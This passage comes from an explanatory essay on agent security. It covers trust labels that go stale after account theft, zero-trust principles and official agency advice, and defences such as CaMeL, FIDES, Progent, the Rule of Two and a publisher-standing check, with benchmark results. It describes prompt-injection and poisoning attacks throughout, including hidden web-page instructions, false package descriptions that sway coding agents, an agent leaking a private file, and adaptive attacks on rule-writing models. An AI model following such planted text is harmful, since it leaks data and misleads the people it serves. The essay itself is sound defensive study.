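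| Gateway's cached list of trusted accounts | 1 hour | 49 hours |
| Search index, rebuilt at 02:00 each night | 17 hours | 65 hours |
| Long agent session that loaded the list on Tuesday | 48 hours, when the session ends | 96 hours |
| Summary in an agent's memory | Never | No limit |

Most companies would probably say that they revoked the account within five minutes, which is true of the login system. Faster detection shortens every window except the last, and it would have helped a good deal with Cline. If the 4,000 installations of the hostile version came at a steady rate, there were about 500 each hour, and withdrawing it after one hour would have prevented about 3,500 of them.

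Detection time matters less when someone in the company makes the change. When an employee leaves, the personnel department knows the date in advance, so D can be zero and the whole window comes from delays in updating copies.

### What remains after removing an account

The memory entry can stay trusted indefinitely because disabling an account affects only checks that look up that account. Suppose the thief posted a note on Tuesday giving a new address for invoice exports, and the agent saved a summary of it. After the account is disabled on Wednesday, a check on the note will fail, but a check on the summary will look up its author, the agent, whose account is still in good standing.

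Giving each output the lowest label among its inputs doesn't fix this. On Tuesday the manager's account was trusted, so the lowest label was "trusted". If the software stored only that label, it has no record linking the summary to the manager's account, so nothing triggers it to work out the label again.

Storing the names of the sources lets the company correct its trust decisions later. With Maloyan and Namiot's gate for sleeper channels, the company could remove the manager from the list of trusted sources. The gate would then block any new, unapproved action that depends on the manager's text, however many times that text has been summarized.

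Distrusting everything a stolen account ever wrote may go much too far. A manager who has worked at the company for ten years will have written many sound notes, and agents will have used them widely. The company would do better to distrust only what the account wrote after the theft. To do that, it needs each text's source and date, and a good estimate of when the theft happened. If investigators date the theft a day too late, some of the thief's notes stay trusted.

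When an employee leaves on good terms, the company should withdraw their authority to give orders but keep their factual notes. A single "trusted" label covers both, so the software has to either keep following the former employee's standing instructions or discard useful knowledge.

### Remedies and their costs

An expiry date is the simplest remedy. If whoever renews a label checks the facts again, a 90-day label can be out of date for at most 90 days, even if nobody notices the change. But shorter limits mean more work. A company with 3,000 approved items would have about 33 to renew each day with a 90-day limit and about 430 with a 7-day limit, and people who face that many renewals will stop reading them. Expiry also doesn't help when a cutoff moves two minutes after an approval. It won't expose an unnoticed account theft either, because the stolen account still has the same name and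 role at renewal.

To catch edits made after approval, the software can tie the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact wording. Changing one character changes the hash, so the approval no longer applies. Srivastava tested checks of this general kind on 100 scenarios, including 40 in which someone had altered the agent's instructions to cause harm. The checks caught 37 of those 40 and wrongly blocked 4 of the 60 legitimate cases. Content filtering caught 14 and wrongly blocked 2.

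Those figures are hard to interpret because the article doesn't give enough detail about how the tested checks worked. Srivastava says that the three missed alterations changed thresholds and conditions but kept to the guide's usual vocabulary. Comparing exact hashes would catch any alteration to an approved text, so the checks must have been less strict than that.

The main drawback of pinning to a hash is that it blocks good changes as well as bad ones. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* describes a flaw in Anthropic's action that let a pull request expose a workflow's secrets. Users who had pinned their workflow to a vulnerable version had to update it themselves, while those who used `@v1` had already received the fix. The same automatic updating would have delivered a malicious release just as quickly. Waiting a few days before adopting any new version would have avoided Cline's eight-hour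 release, but would also leave known flaws open for those days.

A hash also covers only the text itself. In the vendor example, the approved address stays the same when the stranger buys the domain, so its hash still matches. Similarly, a hash of the memory file would not have protected Ash, the agent that saved a link to a constitution, because only the linked page changed.

Checking at the time of use can catch changes outside the text. Just before sending the export, the software could confirm that the vendor is still an active supplier and that the employee who approved the address still has the authority to do so. This delays each action and makes the agent depend on another service. When that service fails, the software must either stop or use an old answer.

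When an agent acts, it should check the author's current role but use the version of the text that the person approved. CodeAnt's attack succeeded because the action rebuilt part of an approval from live data.

Even when software checks a file just before using it, the file can change between the check and the use. Claude Code's file tools used to check that a file was in an approved location and then open it by name. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix for cases where someone replaced a link after the check, so that the tool read or wrote a file somewhere else. In general, software can avoid this by opening the file first and then checking the file it opened.

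These remedies don't repair what the agent has already written. For that, the company has to recall derived content, which means finding every text derived from the hostile note and relabelling, rewriting or deleting it. If agents use each text in five new ones, a single note influences 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 texts after three rounds. To find them, the company needs a record of the sources for every text the agents write, most of which will never need to be recalled.

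Even with a complete record, the company can't recall a sent email or undo what a colleague did after reading it. Within the company's own systems, an agent can rewrite a summary without the hostile note if the company has kept the other original texts. If it hasn't, someone must either delete the whole summary, including its sound parts, or guess which sentences came from the thief.

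## What zero-trust security offers instead, and what it costs

The remedies so far are meant to keep trust labels accurate. Zero trust is a security approach based on the assumption that some trust will be misplaced. A zero-trust system does not grant access based on network location or ownership, and it evaluates each request separately. For an agent, this means paying less attention to who wrote a text and more to what the agent is about to do.

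### From the office network to NIST's tenets

Companies used to protect their computers mainly with a firewall between the office network and the internet. An attacker who got past it could often move from machine to machine with little further checking. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised this weakness in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" in 2010. Google put the idea into practice after attackers broke into its systems in 2009. Its BeyondCorp system, described publicly from 2014, lets employees reach internal applications over the ordinary internet. Access depends on the person and the state of their device, not on whether they are in the office.

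Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard description of zero trust, *Zero Trust Architecture*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection. They illustrate the problem zero trust addresses with an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mingle in a boarding area where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. Labeling all internal text as trusted treats that text like the passengers in the boarding area.

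Five of their seven tenets matter most for agents:

| NIST tenet | What it means for text that an agent reads |
|---|---|
| Network location alone earns no trust | Carries over: text isn't safe because it sits in the company wiki or a private repository |
| Access is granted per session, with the least privilege the task needs | Needs changing: a session is too long, so the check should cover each action |
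| Policy takes account of the requester's identity and current conditions | Needs changing: policy should also take account of whose text led to the request |
| Checks come before access and are strictly enforced | Carries over, if the check runs outside the model |
| The organisation collects information about what happens | Carries over, if the log includes what the agent had read |

Sessions are a problem because an agent can start with a harmless request and read a hostile web page ten minutes later. Rose and colleagues accept a check made "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a person, whose intentions seldom change between opening two files.

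### The requester and the text behind the request

Zero trust depends heavily on identity instead of location. The policy engine must identify the requester before it can decide whether to grant a request, so a mistaken identity can cause a wrong decision as easily as it can in an author filter. Zero trust does limit the damage, because a thief with one employee's account can reach only what that employee may reach, and the engine may detect an unfamiliar laptop or an odd pattern of requests. But Rose and colleagues concede that a thief with a human resources employee's password and computer may still be able to open the employee database.

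Agents add a further problem because the policy engine evaluates whoever requests access, and the author of a web page never requests it. When the agent in accounts tries to send the customer list, the request correctly identifies a known agent on a company server, working for a real employee, with no mention of the stranger who wrote the repair steps. Rose and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker wasn't allowed to do. But their tenets don't cover the text such an agent reads, and they exclude anonymous members of the public, on whom an organisation can't impose its policies.

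An ordinary zero-trust system makes each decision with a function f(u, a, c) of the user u, the action a and the current conditions c. For an agent, the function also needs Π, the set of sources behind the action, giving f(u, a, c, Π), as in Maloyan and Namiot's gate for sleeper channels. Without Π, the system can't distinguish an action the employee chose from one a stranger suggested.

### Official advice in 2026

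*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official advice on securing agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies want a central policy engine to check identity and permission for every request while the agent runs. They warn that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. They also advise issuing credentials for powerful actions only when an agent needs them.

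In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. Limiting the agent to the requester's permissions would stop this employee, but not a malicious IT administrator. For that case, the agencies recommend two measures that each work no matter who makes the request: holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they can't write to the logs.

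Other parts of the advice depend on the model's judgement. The agencies tell developers to set a clear instruction hierarchy in the prompt and say that agents should consider how trustworthy their data sources are. Models follow such rankings unevenly, so these measures are worth having only in addition to the checks outside the model.

Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An organisation that followed it would never let an agent email a customer list or make a payment. This would prevent most of the harm in the examples so far, but it would also rule out many of the jobs companies buy agents to do.

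NIST has so far mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February how zero-trust principles apply to agents and how to set least privilege for a program whose actions are hard to predict. They also proposed tracking the provenance of prompts and data so that policy decisions can use it, which would supply the missing Π. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of them and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

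### Designs that judge the action

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further than the official advice by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. Suppose the accounts employee asks the agent to send the September export to the address in the vendor's last email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, and send the export. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call.

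Hostile text in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before either model read it. The text can still supply a wrong address, which the policy has to catch. Microsoft's FIDES uses similar tags but lets the agent plan as it goes, and blocks sensitive tools once the agent has read untrusted text.

Progent is a reference monitor that restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments, without changing the agent itself. For example, a rule might let the agent send email only to addresses at the company. Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can revise them during the task. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that model, trying to get it to allow the attacker's action. They also point out that Progent checks the values in a tool call without tracking where they came from. If the rules allow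 payments to any account number, Progent won't block a payment to a stranger's account instead of the vendor's.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, needs no new software. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An accounts agent with web search, the customer database and outgoing email has all three, so the company would have to remove one or add supervision. The rule is easy to apply, and the set-up behind GitLost would have violated it. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads strangers' text and can change files might delete a project's code without seeing any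 private data.

### One request from a stolen account

Suppose a thief logs in as the accounts employee and asks the company's agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The table compares this with the same instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads while repairing the export. The comparison assumes typical policies and an agent with the same permissions as the employee.

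| Check | Instruction in a web page | Same instruction from the stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-trust login | Passes, because the real employee is logged in | Stopped only if the device or behaviour looks unusual |
| CaMeL | Stopped, because the page can't add a step to the plan | Passes, because the plan and the address both come from the user |
| FIDES | Stopped, because the agent has read untrusted text | Passes, because it hasn't |
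| Progent | Probably stopped, because rules written for a repair don't allow this email | Passes, because the rules follow the request |
| Rule of Two | Needs supervision, because all three properties are present | Passes without supervision if the session involves no outside input |
| Fixed rule that a second employee must approve sending customer lists | Held for approval | Held for approval |

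The four agent designs treat the user's request as the standard for what the agent may do. They protect an honest user from other people's text but do little when the request itself is hostile. They also do little for the employee who pastes a stranger's repair steps in good faith, because those steps arrive as part of the request.

Some of the thief's requests would still fail. If the agent has only the employee's permissions, it can't open the payroll, and a fixed list of permitted recipients would stop the email. The requests that get through mostly save the thief time, because the thief could log in and download the customer list by hand, although the agent may also find things the thief wouldn't know where to look for.

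The outcome is different if the thief leaves a note in a shared folder for the finance director's agent to find. With CaMeL, the note can't add a step to the director's request, but it can supply a false address for an existing step. Whether the policy accepts that address depends on whether the company labels the folder as trusted. A design that checks actions can therefore still depend on the author labels it was meant to replace.

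### What the tests found

The usual test is AgentDojo, in which an agent does office tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its scope succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels, which are ways for information to leak without anyone sending it directly. In one, the attacker causes an error that reveals something about a secret.

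For Progent, its developers reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues, who build agent-security tools themselves, repeated the test with a small open-weight model, attacks became rarer but so did finished work:

| Type of task | Attack success: undefended | With Progent | Tasks completed: undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
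| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The average combines very different results for different types of task. In banking, Progent stopped nine attacks in ten without reducing the amount of work completed. In email and calendar tasks, it halved the completed work and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded there even without it. The test used only eight user tasks of each type, and the same small model wrote Progent's rules, whereas its developers had used GPT-4o. Rules written by a better model would probably block less legitimate work.

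Choi and colleagues' test with GPT-5.2 supports that, since Progent cut attack success by 27 percentage points and task completion by only 5. The strict version of CaMeL completed less than half the share of tasks it had completed in its designers' own test. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which both systems had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much.

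Whether such a defence is worth its cost depends on what an attack can do. Let q be the share of tasks that someone attacks, h the harm from a successful attack and v the value of a completed task. If a defence lowers attack success by Δs and task completion by Δt, it pays for itself when:

q × Δs × h > Δt × v, or h / v > Δt / (q × Δs)

In the small-model test, Δs was 0.216 and Δt was 0.181. If someone attacks one task in a thousand, Progent is worth using when the harm from a successful attack exceeds the benefit of about 840 completed tasks. With the GPT-5.2 figures, the threshold is about 190. Leaking a customer list surely does more harm than that, but a wrong calendar entry doesn't. The attack rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the defence, but it suggests that a company should use strict checks only for some actions.

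None of these tests shows whether an attacker, such as one with the stolen account, can succeed using only actions that the policy already allows. Narisetty and colleagues say this is the next thing to study.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Benchmarks don't measure how hard such a system is to install. Maiti describes an attempt to build one for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The design has four layers. A sandbox limits what the agent can do to the machine it runs on. A helper program holds the agent's passwords and adds them to outgoing requests, so an attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the connection but can't steal the passwords. The network blocks every internet address that isn't on the agent's list. The last layer, which Maiti considers the weakest, labels outside text in the prompt as untrusted.

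The published measurements come from an earlier stage. On 11 March 2026 an audit agent scanned the nine machines and found four serious problems on three of them, including twelve passwords and keys in one machine's start-up file. The company fixed all four the same day, but some moderate problems stayed open. Maiti gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded or how much work the agents finished, before or after. The paper matches its defences to the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and counts nine as covered, but it bases that count on the design and did not test it by running attacks.

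Much of the design wasn't yet in use, because the sandbox, the password helper and the per-agent address lists belonged to a new system that the company was still moving to. Maiti describes 90 days of progressive improvement, but the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, which is about five weeks.

The planned address lists also can't prevent leaks through the services they permit. They let the research agents reach GitHub, where the agent in GitLost leaked a private file by posting it in a comment. The audit agent is another exception to zero trust, because it can log in to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target and suggests splitting its scanning and repair work between separate systems.

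### Authority limited by subject

One objection to judging actions is that many tasks require the agent to act on outside text. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies a case where this is unavoidable. A user asks a coding agent to add a software package for some purpose, without naming one, and the agent picks from a public registry where publishers write their own descriptions. One publisher adds a false sentence saying that a rival's package has been frozen and its own is the successor. The sentence contains no instruction, and the publisher uses its own account.

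The sentence alone often changed the agent's choice, though models differed widely. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 picked the attacker's package in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 picked it in 43.

CaMeL could not help, because the package name has to come from the registry. It refused all 348 harmless choices under a strict policy that rejected names from untrusted sources, and a permissive policy stopped none of 131 successful attacks. Louck and colleagues wrote both policies because CaMeL comes with none for package registries, but it is hard to think of one that would do better.

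Naming the author didn't help either. When the researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases. The agent repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then treated it as fact. Adding a warning that nobody had checked the claims reduced the successes to 51. With a valid digital signature, the attack succeeded in 69 cases, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

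Their solution is to limit each author to subjects on which that author has standing, meaning the right to make a claim about something. For a speaker s who makes a claim of type p about a subject u:

admissible(s, u, p) if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

A publisher may describe its own package. It may make claims about another package only if the registry has listed that publisher in AUTHORITY(p) for claims of that type. A language model works out what each sentence is about, and a simple lookup checks whether the publisher is allowed to make the claim, so nobody has to find out whether the rival package is really frozen. If the publisher isn't allowed to make the claim, the software deletes the sentence and the agent chooses again.

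This check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks without changing any of the 348 harmless choices, and made each decision about 13% more expensive. An attacking model that knew how the check worked changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The check was less effective on thirteen other models, where it missed about a tenth of the otherwise successful attacks. It also can't stop a publisher from lying about its own package, which is how the strongest published attack of this kind works.

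Louck and colleagues tested product and package choices, not instructions from employees, but a company could apply the idea to employees by replacing a single "internal" label with permissions for specific tasks. For example, it might let only its three purchasing staff change a vendor's address. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, as assumed earlier, the chance that a thief gets at least one account with that authority falls from 86% with 2,000 accounts to 0.3% with three. Under this rule, a marketing employee's note about the vendor's address would have no effect, whether or not the employee was honest.

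The company would have to list who has standing on each subject and update the list when people change jobs, so it can go stale like any other label. The list also gives a determined attacker three obvious accounts to target.

### Approval fatigue

Many of these designs fall back on asking a person for approval, and that person may stop reading the requests if there are too many. Narisetty and colleagues call this approval fatigue but don't measure it.

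Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Reviewing each request for 15 seconds takes 50 minutes a day, and the reviewer sees a hostile one about every 50 working days, by which time approving has become a habit. If the agent asks only about new recipients, large payments and deletions, there might be five requests a day. The reviewer could spend three minutes on each and still finish in 15 minutes.

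The company must then be able to tolerate mistakes in the 195 actions that no longer need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting actions by how much harm they could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. They also say that designers or operators should decide when the agent has to ask for approval. If the agent decided, hostile text could cause it to act without asking.

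The reviewer also needs accurate information. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the agent's explanation repeated the false claim that had misled it. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient, the attachment and their sources from the software's own records rather than the agent's summary.

### Second approvers

Asking the requester to approve an action doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the requester's account, since the thief will approve it. For actions that could do serious harm, the company can require a second person's approval. The thief in the accounts example would then have to steal a second account or persuade a colleague to approve. The second approver should come from a short list, because if any of the other 1,999 employees could approve, the thief would only need to steal the least protected of their accounts.

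Requiring a second approver slows work down, and an agent repairing an export at night may have to wait until morning. Banks accept such delays for large transfers, and few companies email out their customer list often enough for the delay to matter. A colleague who trusts the requester may also approve the request without looking at it.

The directorate and its partners suggest letting several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and adding a person for the most serious ones. Agents are faster and don't get bored, but they may all make the same mistake. If three agents each miss 5% of attacks independently, all three miss the same attack with probability:

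0.05³ = 0.000125, or about one in 8,000

If the agents run on the same model and read the same hostile text, the rate could stay close to 5%. Doug and Mira's agreement about their owner's account was weak evidence for the same reason. An approving agent should be more useful if it sees only the user's original request and the proposed action, because an attacker then has less text to mislead it with.

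### Delay and dependence on the policy engine

The time and money needed to check every action vary widely. In Narisetty and colleagues' runs, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because a model kept writing and revising the rules. Maiti's sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible next to a model that takes half a second to three seconds to reply. Fixed rules in ordinary code take little compute to run, but someone has to write them for every tool and keep them up to date.

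Rose and colleagues warn that a whole organisation may stop working if its central policy engine becomes unreachable, and that an administrator who can edit the engine's rules can make mistakes or unauthorised changes. A company that adopts zero trust because it worries about insiders therefore gives a few insiders control over everyone's access. It can reduce that risk by logging every rule change and requiring a second person to approve it.

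### Keeping authors in the record

Software that judges an agent's actions can still record who wrote each text, without giving the text any authority. This answers a final objection, that holding someone accountable when an agent does harm requires knowing who wrote what. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie each agent's actions to the person who authorised them, in a log that nobody can alter. The directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a job, it becomes hard to tell which decision caused an error.

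For text-based attacks such as Costello's on ServiceNow, the log has to record the sources behind each action as well as the person who started the agent. A wrong name is less dangerous in a log than in an access check, because investigators can spend days working out whether the employee or a thief was using the account, while an access check has to be right before the email goes out.
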